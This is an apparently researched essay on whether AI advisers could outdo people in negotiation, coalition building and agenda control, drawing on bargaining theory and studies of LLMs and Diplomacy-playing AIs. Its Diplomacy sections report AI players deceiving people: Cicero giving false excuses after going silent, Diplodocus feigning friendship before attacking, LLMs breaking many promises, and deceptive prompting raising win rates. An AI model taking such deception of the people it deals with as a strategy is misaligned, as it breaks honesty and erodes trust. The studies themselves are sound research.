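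*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) found a problem that matters more for an adviser, which is that models selling a car did worse when they were told what the buyer wanted. The models negotiated ten terms of the sale, and some were given the other side's wants in rough order of importance. On a scale from 0 for walking away to 1 for an ideal deal, the sellers' average result fell from 0.446 without this information to 0.402 with it, while the buyers' rose from 0.650 to 0.719. The information should have helped the sellers, since a seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a premium interior can charge more for it.

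In their written reasoning, the seller models identified the buyer's priorities early and mostly correctly, but they then gave the buyer what it wanted without getting enough in return. The first price that either side mentioned was a much better predictor of the final price than how much the two sides cared about price. When Cosentino and colleagues made the models name a concession and a demand before every offer, efficiency did not clearly improve, and the share of failed talks among informed models rose from 13 to 20 percent.

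In Fearon's model, State A gained from knowing its opponent only if it used that knowledge, which Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 did not do. Both AI models date from the first four months of 2025, so the finding describes AI as it was 20 to 23 months ago.

Older kinds of software can also beat language models when the only thing to negotiate is a number. In *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026) simulated a freight market in which shippers and carriers haggled over prices while competing for partners. They compared nine language models with the study's two strongest conventional programs, one that calculated the offer with the best expected result and one that learned by imitating good offers. The language models lost 32 of 36 comparisons by a significant margin and won none.

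The paper appeared in November 2026 but covers only models small enough to run on a single workstation. The best of them, Llama 3.3, is two years old. It made the highest raw profit of any shipper, though its lead was not statistically significant. One version of DeepSeek-R1 found a partner only 2.5 percent of the time because its answers took longer than the 90-second limit, a result that reflects the researchers' hardware more than the model's bargaining ability.

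A study with still older models helps to show how far ordinary human bargaining falls short of the largest possible gain. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), groups of three traded colored chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In the version with three colors, groups of people achieved 59 percent of the largest possible total gain, and groups of GPT-4o agents 62 percent. Groups using a program that kept track of what each player would probably accept, and chose its offers accordingly, achieved between 74 and 80 percent, depending on the version. The researchers never mixed people with machines, so the results don't show how they would do against each other. The two models in the study, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, date from the spring of 2024.

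Liang and Xu tested the newest models of any of these studies. They ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, the most recent of which, GPT-5.2, is now a year old. A buyer who privately knew the likely demand for a product bargained with a seller who did not. The weakest models signed contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, while the strongest never did. The models almost always reached agreement, but they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for ideal players. When delay was costly, the extra rounds wasted between 21 and 34 percent of the possible surplus.

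More capable models created more value but did not reliably claim a larger share of it. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer took 37.9 percent of the surplus and the weaker GPT-5-mini took 35.2 percent. Alibaba's best model kept only 27 percent when it sold to the best models from the other companies. The level of patience that Liang and Xu assigned to each side mattered far more, accounting for 90 percent of the variation in the split that their design could explain, much as Rubinstein's model predicts.

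### Compared with the best people

Premise 1 requires AI to have much more strategic skill than the best people. PieArena provides the most direct evidence on two-party talks. It found that GPT-5 had a modest lead over trained students, and only when price was the sole issue. But GPT-5 is now 16 months old, and some of the relevant abilities have improved very quickly. In the same study, GPT-4.1 calculated the value of its own deals correctly only 5.4 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2, released eight months later, always did. Today's best models are probably stronger negotiators than GPT-5. Newer tests do not always show how far ahead of people these models are, because many set models against each other, as in the 15,000 simulated talks described in Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026).

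The students may be a better benchmark than they seem. Zhu and colleagues cite 2011 research by Herbst and Schwarz that found trained students at this level do about as well as professional negotiators. But the premise is about the best people, and a class average is weak evidence of how well they would do. The students were also playing for course credit and a lottery prize, whereas a minister whose career depends on the outcome might prepare for weeks, consult colleagues and refuse to be hurried.

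The typed chats also suited the AI. Both sides knew exactly what each term was worth to them, and nobody could bring in a new partner or pause to consult a friend. Real talks can last for months, which gives an AI more evidence about the other side but also gives that side time to notice how the AI bargains. A negotiator in real talks must also learn what her own side wants. In Project Swap, Claude agents interviewed people for about five minutes and then ranked books on their behalf. Anthropic found that an agent and its owner agreed on which of two books was better 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The agents traded well, and the market fell short mainly because they knew too little about the people they represented. A party leader's preferences are harder to discover than a taste in books, and she may not know which ministry she would give up until someone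 asks for it.

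## Building majorities and controlling the agenda

Bargaining among three parties is very different from bargaining between two, because two of the three can form a majority and may leave the third with nothing. When only two parties bargain and fail to agree, each keeps what it already had. Suppose three parties must divide a fund of 30 million, and any two of them can settle the division. They start with 10 million each. A and B would both do better by taking 15 million each and leaving C with nothing. C can then offer A 20 million and keep 10 million. That leaves B with nothing, so B can offer C 15 million and keep 15 million. Some pair can always gain by replacing the latest deal, so the bidding has no natural end.

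Game theorists call an outcome stable if no group with the power to replace it could make all its members better off by doing so. The set of stable outcomes is called the core, and in this game it is empty. Any two parties can take the whole 30 million, so they would break away from any split that gave them less between them. A stable split would therefore have to give each of the three pairs at least 30 million, for a total of 90 million. But each party belongs to two pairs, so the pairs' shares always add up to 60 million. No party can guarantee itself any share, because the other two can always exclude it.

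Skill can therefore change the outcome more here than it could between the towns, whose outside options kept the split within a fixed range. With the same votes, a party leader could end up with anything from nothing to nearly the whole fund. But a clever deal is also less secure, because the excluded party can offer one of the partners more the next day.

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that, where one side's gain is another's loss, politicians form minimum winning coalitions, which are just large enough to win, because every unnecessary partner wants a share. In the 100-seat parliament of the opening example, the leader of the 20-seat party can reach a majority in four ways without a spare partner. A coalition with the 25-seat and 10-seat parties has 55 seats, and the other three have 60 or 65. If partners divide the ministries in proportion to their seats, she gets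 36 percent of them in the smallest coalition and 31 percent in the largest. Good forecasts also help her keep a larger share, since a leader who doubts one partner's word has to give a share to another in reserve.

### The advantage of making the proposal

Real parliaments limit the bidding by deciding who may propose. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models how much that right is worth. In the simplest version, a random draw selects one of three members to propose how to divide a prize, and the others can only vote yes or no. If the proposal fails, the draw is repeated, and the delay makes the prize worth slightly less.

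Before a proposer is drawn, the three members are in identical positions, so each expects a third of the prize. If a prize of 1 in the next round is worth δ today, a member who votes no can expect the equivalent of δ/3. The proposer offers one colleague that amount, offers the other nothing and keeps 1 − δ/3, which is close to two thirds when the members are patient (δ near 1). In Baron and Ferejohn's model with n members, the proposer needs (n − 1)/2 other votes, offers δ/n for each and keeps 1 − δ(n − 1)/(2n). With patient members, that share falls toward one half as the legislature grows.

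When three members divide 30 million, the proposer gets 20 million, one partner gets 10 million and the third member gets nothing. The proposer's advantage comes entirely from being drawn to propose, so it can arise even when all three are equally clever.

People play this game less ruthlessly. In laboratory tests by Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), proposers took more than their partners, and coalitions shrank toward the minimum when nobody could amend the proposal. When members could amend it, they divided the money more equally and took longer to agree. The proposer's advantage seems even smaller in real cabinets. *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol* cites research finding that each party's share of the ministries in coalition governments was roughly proportional to the votes it contributed, a pattern known as Gamson's law. One possible explanation comes from a model by Snyder,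 Ting and Ansolabehere (2001), in which a proposer can usually replace one large partner with several small ones, so a party's bargaining power matches its number of votes.

If seats largely determine how coalition partners divide the cabinet, an adviser can do little to change a party's share. Advice may matter more for getting the party into the cabinet, because a party left out gets no ministries however many seats it holds.

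### Choosing the order of the votes

A chair who controls the agenda can do more than make one offer, because the chair chooses which proposals the members vote on and in what order. Suppose a city committee of three, led by a chair who has no vote, must choose among four transport plans. Plan a is a tram line, b is a bus network and c is a set of cycle lanes. Plan d is the same tram line built by a more expensive contractor, who is a friend of the chair.

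| Member | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b, buses | a, tram | d, costly tram | c, cycle lanes |
| 2 | c, cycle lanes | b, buses | a, tram | d, costly tram |
| 3 | a, tram | d, costly tram | c, cycle lanes | b, buses |

The chair first puts the tram against the buses, and the buses win with the votes of members 1 and 2. Members 2 and 3 then choose the cycle lanes over the buses. Finally, members 1 and 3 choose the costly tram over the cycle lanes. The committee has chosen the costly tram (d), although all three members prefer the first tram (a). The chair got this result through the order of the votes alone, without lying, changing anyone's mind or spending money, and could have got any of the other three plans with a different order.

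The trick works because the majority preferences form a circle. Buses beat the tram, cycle lanes beat buses, the costly tram beats cycle lanes, and the ordinary tram beats the costly one. If one plan had beaten each of the others, it would have won whatever the order of the votes.

In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) proved that such circles are normal when policies differ in more than one respect, such as the tax rate and the size of the army. He assumed that each voter has a favorite combination and prefers whatever is closer to it, and that every combination can be beaten by some other in a majority vote. The second assumption almost always holds in two or more dimensions, because an unbeatable combination would have to lie on every line that splits the voters in half. Under these conditions, a series of majority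 votes can lead from any policy to any other, however extreme. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, McKelvey (1979) extended the result to much more general preferences and showed that the votes can end at a policy that everyone likes less than some alternative, as in the transport committee. If the only issue is the tax rate, the middle voter's favorite rate beats all the others.

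This is probably the strongest theoretical case for the power of advice. To exploit the theorem, a chair has to know what the voters want, and the voters have to choose the option they prefer at each step, but she needs no extra money or votes. Ten proposals can come up in about 1.8 million different orders, which a laptop can check quickly. It is harder to find out how a majority would vote on each of the 45 possible pairs, and an AI with access to every speech and past vote might do that much better than any human chair.

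In the 1970s, a flying club had to choose a new fleet of aircraft, and one member designed the agenda to produce the fleet they preferred. The other members, who did not know this, followed the agenda and chose that fleet. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), which grew out of the episode, concludes that in some circumstances a person can control a group's decision through the agenda alone.

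The economist Charles Plott, who worked on that research, was more cautious about the club itself. The designer had known little about the other members' preferences, so the club might have chosen the same fleet anyway. Plott (1986) explains in *Dimensions of Parallelism* that the researchers later gave laboratory volunteers cash incentives based on a questionnaire that club members had filled in. Changing the agenda changed what the volunteers chose, even though their incentives stayed the same.

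### Changing what the dispute is about

Riker coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of winning by rearranging the choices instead of changing people's opinions. One form is choosing the order of votes. Another is bringing a new dimension into a dispute so that it divides people who were on the same side. Discover Society's *Framing unpopular policies and creating policy winners* (2018) presents this as a way for policymakers to win after heavy defeats on an issue, when ordinary persuasion has failed.

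One of Riker's cases was a 1956 bill to give American states federal money for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from Harlem, wanted to deny the money to segregated schools. According to Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122*, the House voted 225 to 192 to exclude any state that failed to comply with the Supreme Court's decisions. It then rejected the amended bill. Southern Democrats who wanted the money would not accept it on those terms, and Riker argued that Republicans who opposed any school aid had voted for the amendment to defeat the bill.

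On his reading, one majority preferred the original bill to no bill, another preferred the amended bill to the original, and a third preferred no bill to the amended one. This is the same kind of circle as in the transport committee. Later scholars questioned whether the original bill ever had a majority, and if it didn't, it would have failed without the amendment too. But Powell used the method more than once, and Today in Civil Liberties History's *"Powell Amendment" Blocks Federal Education Bill Over Segregation Issue* credits him with repeatedly blocking school-aid bills between 1954 and 1965.

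Segregation could split the supporters of school aid because it already mattered enormously to them. An adviser can look for an issue like that, but can't be sure one exists.

Scholars disagree about how often majority preferences form cycles, in which every option loses to some other option. The political scientist Gerry Mackie argued that they seldom do and that Riker had misread his historical examples. Ingham (2013) finds no solid evidence that discussion before a vote makes cycles rarer, and thinks Mackie greatly overstates his case. The answer matters a great deal for the value of advice, because a chair gains nothing from reordering the votes if one option beats all the others.

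### Members who look ahead

McKelvey's chair also relies on voters who treat each vote as if it were the last. Suppose the transport committee's chair announces the whole order in advance. Member 2 likes the cycle lanes best, but she sees that they would lose the final vote to the costly tram, which she likes least, so she votes for the buses when they come up against the cycle lanes. Member 1 does the same, and the buses go on to beat the costly tram. More generally, Osborne (2025), in *Sequential pairwise voting*, finds that when each vote eliminates one option, voters who look ahead don't end up with one outcome when they would all prefer another.

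*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) examines a committee with exactly these preferences, where a is the existing plan and the chair likes d best, then c, then b. If she has to announce the order of votes in advance and the members look ahead, the best she can get is the cycle lanes. She puts them against the tram first and has the winner face the buses. The members know that the tram would lose to the buses, and two of them prefer cycle lanes to buses, so those two vote for the cycle lanes in both rounds.

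She gets the costly tram after all if there are at least three rounds before a fixed deadline and she can choose each proposal after seeing the previous vote. She starts by proposing the buses. If the members refuse, she can still get the cycle lanes in the two remaining rounds. If they accept, she can get the costly tram. Members 1 and 3 understand her plan but vote for the buses because they prefer the costly tram to the cycle lanes.

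The deadline is essential. Without one, the members refuse the cycle lanes because they know she would then replace them with the costly tram, and the best she can get is the buses.

Ali and colleagues proved that, given enough rounds, such a chair always gets her favorite policy if, for every other policy, there is an alternative that she and a majority both prefer to it. This condition almost always holds in the standard model when policies vary in at least three ways. It also holds when the chair can add money or local projects to a bill, in which case three rounds are enough under majority rule. An adviser could therefore tell a chair to attach a settled issue to a disputed one, or to create a deadline where none existed.

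A chair may not need to know in advance what the members will accept. Evdokimov (2024), in *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters*, studied a chair who keeps making proposals to members with private information until they accept one. If the members are very patient and their information is equally good and nearly perfect, she can do as well as if she knew everything. That slightly weakens the case for an AI adviser, since she can learn from the members' refusals some of what the adviser would have told her.

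### What holds a chair back

In all these examples only the chair can make proposals, but most real chairs have much less freedom. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that British and American parliamentary procedure normally requires the existing policy to enter the voting last. If the existing plan is the ordinary tram, only the buses can beat it in that last vote, so no order of earlier votes will get the chair her friend's contract.

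Feld and colleagues also examined how far a chair can pull policy away from the center. They drew every line that splits the voters' favorite points in half and found the smallest circle that touches all of them. Their geometry implies that a single vote can move policy farther from the circle's center by at most the circle's diameter. If the circle has a radius of 1 and the chair's favorite policy lies 20 from its center, she needs at least ten successful votes to move policy there from the center. The proposals may also have to swing wildly from one side to the other, which members would probably notice.

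Committees can remove the circles altogether by having members vote on one issue at a time. *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) analyses this kind of voting. Suppose three members are setting budgets for roads and schools. The first wants 10 million for roads and 50 million for schools, the second wants 30 and 10, and the third wants 50 and 30. If they vote on each budget separately, the middle figure wins each vote, so roads and schools get 30 million each, whichever comes first. A chair who could combine the budgets in a single bill could instead offer 40 for roads and 20 for schools. The second and third members would vote for it, because it is closer to what each of them wants than 30 each. A rule requiring separate votes prevents this, unless the chair can first persuade a majority to change the rule.

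Voters can also reject the chair's proposal, and the outcome they expect if they do limits the chair in the same way that an outside option does. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) studies an official who proposes a budget that voters can only accept or reject. Suppose the deciding voter wants to spend 100 million and dislikes overspending as much as underspending. If rejection means a budget of 60 million, he will accept anything up to 140 million. If it means 90 million, he will accept no more than 110 million. A cleverer official cannot change these limits without changing the budget that follows a rejection.

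Party discipline leaves even less room to change results by reordering votes. If 55 members have signed a common program and their parties can punish rebels, the same majority wins every vote in any order. The maneuvering then happens in the talks that produce the program, which may have no chair to control the agenda.

Members may also resent a chair who exploits the agenda. Fischbacher and Schudy (2010), in *Agenda Setting and Reciprocal Vote Trading*, tested this in laboratory committees that voted on several bills in sequence. Members often traded votes in ways that favored the early bills, even when the chair had chosen the order for selfish reasons, although the researchers had expected some members to punish a manipulative chair. Their participants changed groups between rounds, whereas members of a parliament deal with the same chair for years and can eventually unite against her.

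The most serious obstacle is that someone has to become chair first. Interest groups value the position enough to give larger campaign contributions to legislators with procedural authority, according to research cited by Ali and colleagues. A client who is already chair might gain a great deal from better advice. Anyone else has to win the position through an election, seniority or a vote of colleagues, so agenda control can hardly be won with advice alone.

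### Advice for members without the chair

An adviser can still protect a client who has no control over the agenda. Member 2 of the transport committee could avoid the costly tram by looking two votes ahead, which is hard in a long meeting with dozens of amendments but easy for a machine. She could also demand that the chair announce the full order of votes in advance, or that the committee vote on each issue separately. If every member had such an adviser, tricks that depend on shortsighted voters would mostly stop working, but those that work even on farsighted voters would survive. Widespread advice might therefore help a chair with a firm deadline more than one who only controls the order of votes.

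If the rules allow amendments, an ordinary member who does not control the agenda can still propose one that divides a bill's supporters, as Powell did in the House. This is probably the best option for a client with few resources, since it requires only a seat and a good understanding of what other members care about. It is better suited to blocking a bill than to passing one. Powell's amendment won its vote, but in 1956 it produced neither school aid nor desegregated schools.

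Otherwise the client has to build a majority by making offers, like the leader of the 20-seat party. Her adviser can tell her that either the 15-seat or the 10-seat party would complete a majority with her and the 25-seat party, so she can let the two compete for the place. The adviser should also warn her that the 25-seat party could leave her and form a majority with the 30-seat party alone, and that the 10-seat party could leave to form one with the 30-seat and 15-seat parties. Her rivals can work this out too, but they may not know that the leader of the 10-seat party fears a new election. That fear makes him willing to join for a smaller offer and, as long as leaving would risk an election, less likely to defect.

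## AI players in games of shifting alliances

The leader of the 20-seat party can calculate which parties would give her a majority, but not which of them will keep a promise. Much of the research on how AI handles that problem uses Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players each run a European power from 1901 onward. A player wins by controlling 18 of the map's 34 supply centers. Before each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs, then write secret orders for their armies and fleets, which all take effect at once. A unit can support another player's attack, so much of the bargaining is about who will support whom, but the rules don't require anyone to keep a promise. Meta AI, whose researchers built the best-known artificial player, compares the game to a mix of Risk, poker and the television show *Survivor*.

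### How Cicero worked

Programs can master chess or two-player poker by playing against themselves. In those games one side's gain is the other's loss, and self-play leads toward a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that this guarantee disappears once players can gain by cooperating. One self-play program reached a superhuman level in two-player versions of Diplomacy but did poorly in games with several people, because it had learned habits that its potential allies did not share. A superhuman adviser on coalitions would likewise need more than practice against copies of itself, since it would also have to learn what people expect of an ally.

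Bakhtin and colleagues built Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy player, from two parts. A planning engine predicted the other players' moves and chose Cicero's, and a language model wrote the messages.

The engine's predictions started from records of human games. In simplified form, it gave each possible move, a, a probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ). Here τ(a) is how often people make that move after a similar conversation, Q(a) is what the move is worth to the player making it, and λ sets how much weight human habit gets. Suppose England has promised Cicero peace, and people who make such promises attack anyway 20 percent of the time. If attacking is worth no more to England than peace, the engine predicts an attack with probability 20 percent. That probability rises to about 40 percent if attacking is worth λ more than peace, and to about 83 percent if it is worth 3λ more. Cicero therefore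 relied less on a promise when the other player had more to gain by breaking it, but it never directly judged whether a message was honest.

After the engine chose moves for Cicero and for the player it was talking to, the language model wrote a message to fit those moves. This model was small, with 2.7 billion parameters, and was trained on almost 13 million messages that people sent during online games. Filters then removed nonsense, messages that contradicted the plan, and messages that would probably leave Cicero worse off.

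Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its 82 human opponents. An even split among seven players would give each 14.3 percent. Cicero ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game and won a tournament with 21 participants. The organizers did not tell the other players in advance that any particular game included an AI, and Bakhtin and colleagues found no in-game message suggesting that anyone had noticed. But each round of negotiation lasted only five minutes, which suits a machine that can hold six conversations at once. Cicero also evaluated its messages only by their effect on the current turn's moves, not by how they might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

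### Better moves, weaker persuasion

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Cicero's success reflected social skill by measuring the talking and the moves separately. The Washington Post had called the model "adept at negotiation and trickery". The researchers ran 24 games with two to four people in each and copies of Cicero in the other seats. This time the human players knew that they were playing with a computer, but not which powers it controlled. They entered their planned moves before each round of talks and marked their own lies, as well as any messages they received that they thought were lies.

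Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. Comparing players of the same power is fairer. Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centers as Austria, where people averaged 1.0, and 6.9 as Turkey, where they averaged 1.1. As Italy it did hardly better than people, averaging 4.1 centers to their 3.9.

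People were much better than Cicero at persuading other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues counted an attempt at persuasion as successful if the player made a suggested move that was not in their original plan. People's attempts to persuade other people succeeded 21.1 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent for Cicero's. Cicero was also harder to persuade, with 8.6 percent of human attempts succeeding.

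Distrust may explain part of that gap. Players became good at spotting Cicero as a game went on, and they suspected that 14.4 percent of its messages were lies, twice the rate for messages from people. Yet the researchers' software detected fewer broken commitments by Cicero than by people, though only about half of those it flagged were real. People told Cicero 273 deliberate lies and told one another 45, though they sent Cicero only a little over twice as many messages as they sent one another. They were also poor judges of honesty, and correctly identified only five of the lies that other people told them.

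In another 180 games, every player was a copy of Cicero and only three of the seven could send messages. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centers. Sending meaningful messages instead of random ones added at most 0.2, a difference that could easily be chance. But copies of Cicero rarely persuade each other, so these games are weak evidence of what good messages might achieve with people.

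In games among people, certain kinds of talk are correlated with success. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label the tactics in messages from about 4,000 online games. Players who discussed specific moves more tended to gain more supply centers that game year (a correlation of 0.24), as did players who built rapport (0.20). The larger correlation accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in gains, and part of it may arise because players with good prospects have more to discuss.

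Cicero's record is therefore weak evidence that AI has superhuman social skill. Much of its lead came from working out what armies and fleets could do on a known map. Coalition talks have no close equivalent, because the moves in a parliament are mostly offers, promises and votes. Still, the planning engine had to predict what the other players would do, which is a large part of what a party leader wants from an adviser. An advice-only AI also leaves the persuading to its client, and researchers have since tried this arrangement with Cicero.

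### Strategies that experts avoid

Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero, described its tactics in *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026). Cicero's messages had to match its plans, so it could not easily deny an attack it was about to make. Instead, it went silent, because every honest message it drafted would have hurt its position and the filters rejected them all. On the next turn it would often apologize for not having seen the other player's message in time, probably because people in the training data often said this after a silence. The excuse was false, but players frequently accepted it and kept cooperating, as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same person.

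Zijlstra was even more surprised by Diplodocus, a Meta program that played a version of the game without talking. In one game, it played Italy and moved into one of his home centers in Austria, which players usually take as an act of war. It then built fleets instead of armies and made several moves that seemed only to protect his units. He took these as an offer of friendship, started to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed. Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack. In another game, it abandoned all of England, its homeland, and later retook it from a stronger position.

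As Germany, Diplodocus built mainly fleets, which left its border with France almost undefended. Most French players did not attack, because a Germany with few armies didn't seem to threaten them. Zijlstra thinks that experienced players could raise their average results by copying this opening, but he won't play it himself because it feels "uncomfortably committal". This is only one expert's account, and he worked on one of the systems, but it raises a difficulty for political advice. Suppose a cautious strategy reliably wins 20 percent of the board, while a bold one wins 60 percent half the time and nothing the other half. The bold strategy averages 30 percent, so it is better over 40 games. But a party leader whose first failure would end her career may reasonably prefer the cautious one, and an adviser that aimed only for the best average would serve her badly.

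### General-purpose models

Cicero and Diplodocus could only play Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduced software that lets ordinary language models play the full game by turning the board into text. Each ranked model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model from the French company Mistral. Larger models generally did better, with OpenAI's o3 slightly ahead of Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot. None of them was a polished player, and between 6 and 14 percent of their orders broke the rules.

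These models often broke their promises. Duffy and colleagues had GPT-4o identify the promises that four of the models made and check them against the next set of orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke about 35 percent and Kimi K2 about 51 percent. All four usually kept promises to stay neutral, which required little sacrifice, and usually broke promises to support another player's units. The models probably broke some promises through incompetence, because failing to act also counted as breaking a promise.

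To study persuasion, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which all six other powers regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave the model playing Turkey one round of talks to win some of them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, empathy or fairness. But a single small model, Mistral-Small, played all six powers, so the result may reflect only that model's weaknesses.

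As a player gained territory, the others usually grew cooler toward it, and every model except Claude Opus 4 came to see the others more as enemies when it was ahead. o3 stayed on good terms with the other players even though it usually built a large military, but those good relations may have held it back. Without talking, o3 beat Kimi K2's score by 3.1 points, but with talking the lead shrank to 0.65, which could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's friendships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, a leader who grows by staying popular may eventually find her growth limited by that popularity.

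A model's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten when prompted to attack, instead of three. Every's *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* reports that similar coaching turned GPT-5 "from a patsy into a formidable contender". Tests with plain instructions therefore probably underestimate what these models can do for a determined user.

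The best recent comparison with people comes from a simpler game. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a four-player war game with only 12 territories, a design meant to reduce the importance of military skill relative to skill with allies. Each player has a secret goal, sees only part of the map, and can open one private negotiation per turn. Forty students and faculty members from Berkeley played 82 games, each against three AI opponents, and won 41.5 percent of them. A mixture of six AI models playing from the same starting positions won 22 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February 2026, won 44.6 percent, which is not a statistically significant difference from the human result. It faced only other AI models, so nobody knows how it would have done against the students.

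Negotiation mattered far more in the games run by O'Neill and colleagues than in the games between copies of Cicero. When they barred one agent from all negotiation, its win rate fell from 22.2 to 12.3 percent. The difference is probably due to the simpler map, which leaves less to gain from clever moves. The value of social skill in politics will likewise depend on how much other factors affect the outcome.

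The human players also drove harder bargains. They promised to send troops to an opponent in about one of every 16 deals, while the mixture of AI models did so in more than one of every three. The car sellers in Cosentino and colleagues' experiment had a similar weakness, as they identified what the buyer wanted but gave it away for too little. Better instructions again removed much of the weakness. When O'Neill and colleagues told agents to bargain more aggressively, their win rate rose from 22.2 percent to 30.9 percent. Agents told to deceive when necessary improved from the same baseline to 32.7 percent. Those gains came against other AI models in single games, so agents that lied did not carry a bad reputation into later games.

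Models that beat other models may not beat people. *SLS-Bench v1*, an exploratory project that tests models in a game of alliances and betrayal, reports that Gemini 3 won 70 percent of its games against other models and 3.7 percent against humans. The project is too informal to be strong evidence, but it is a reason for caution about newer results that don't involve people. In *Agent Island* (2026), 49 models played 999 games of cooperation, conflict and persuasion against one another. GPT-5.5 came first with an estimated skill of 5.64, far ahead of GPT-5.2 in second place with 3.10. Models are clearly and quickly getting better at outmaneuvering other models, but in the strongest evidence involving people, the best model tested still performed only about as well as a group of students and faculty.

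### What the AI label costs

The players who distrusted Cicero were reacting both to what it did and to the fact that it was an AI. An experiment from November 2026 isolated the second reaction. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) describes how 2,234 people played in groups of three, with 12 points to divide in each of ten rounds. Any two players could settle the division and leave the third with nothing, as in the game over the 30 million fund. The points lost value every second, so delay hurt everyone. The screen labeled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but all the players were human. They could not send messages and did not know how their own position appeared to the others.

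In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18 percent less than the £0.879 that players labeled human earned. The gap did not clearly shrink over the ten rounds. It was almost twice as large in groups where two of the three players were labeled human as in groups where only one was.

About 71 percent of the gap between players labeled AI and those labeled human came from worse terms in the agreements that included players labeled AI. These players were also part of the final agreement less often, in 83.5 percent of rounds compared with 88.2 percent for players labeled human. The difference in terms was already present in the first offer. When a player labeled human faced one opponent with each label, the opening proposal gave the opponent labeled human 3.3 points on average and the one labeled AI 2.4. Players labeled AI got less even when all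 three players accepted a deal.

Godazgar and colleagues expected the penalty to be smaller if people thought a human would benefit. They told half the participants that the AI players were independent agents and the other half that other people might have delegated their decisions to an AI. The penalty was £0.160 per round with the first description and £0.148 with the second, a small difference. But the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could range from cutting the penalty by about half to increasing it by more than a third.

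The experiment used a simple game and an American online sample, and people who can talk to an AI might come to treat it differently. Even so, 18 percent is large compared with the advantages AI negotiators have shown. GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the surplus against business students when price was the only issue. An 18 percent cut would reduce that share to about 49 percent and erase its lead, though this comparison is rough because the two games are so different.

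A party leader who sent an AI to coalition talks in her place might therefore start at a disadvantage, even if everyone knew that it spoke for her. If she goes herself and consults the AI in the evening, the other leaders see only a human colleague, so advice-only AI may be more effective than an AI that negotiates openly. This protection could depend on secrecy, since Godazgar and colleagues did not test how people treat a human who is known to take a machine's advice. If people penalize her too, a rival who discovers the adviser has a good reason to tell the other parties.

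## How much of the advantage survives when a person acts on the advice

A party leader who negotiates in person may ignore her AI adviser's advice, soften it or deliver it badly. Premise 2 is that the advantage survives this. Most experiments with AI negotiators cannot test the premise, because the AI negotiates directly. A better test compares the same AI as negotiator and as adviser to a person, changing nothing else.

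### Adviser, coach and delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) ran such a test with 243 people. (This Zhu is not the one who led PieArena.) Groups of three played the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues had used to compare people with AI agents. On each turn, one player proposed a trade, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined.

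Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. As an adviser, it suggested a move first, and the player could use, change or ignore it. As a coach, it commented on a move the player had already drafted. As a delegate, it made the move for the player, who chose each turn whether to use it but couldn't veto its move. An AI that only gives advice can fill only the first two roles.

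Players did best with the delegate, but only 19 percent said they would choose it for a future game, while 44 percent would choose the adviser, 15 percent the coach and 21 percent no AI. In an earlier study, groups without AI had achieved 53.7 percent of the largest possible gain. Groups with access to the delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more, those with the coach 2.6 and those with the adviser 0.6.

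The delegate's effect is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after correcting for tests of three kinds of help (p = 0.10). Access to a delegate gained an individual player 2.8 points on a baseline of 17.9. Adjusting for the one-third of players who never let the delegate make an offer raises this to about 4.3 points, compared with 0.3 points for the adviser. None of these gains for individual players is statistically significant.

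Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter". Players with an adviser asked for its help with 55 percent of their offers and sent about 71 percent of its suggestions unchanged, so only about 39 percent of their offers were exactly what the AI had recommended. The coach had even less influence. After getting its comments, 30.5 percent of its users changed an offer, and players kept their first decision to accept or decline 96 percent of the time, even when the coach recommended the opposite.

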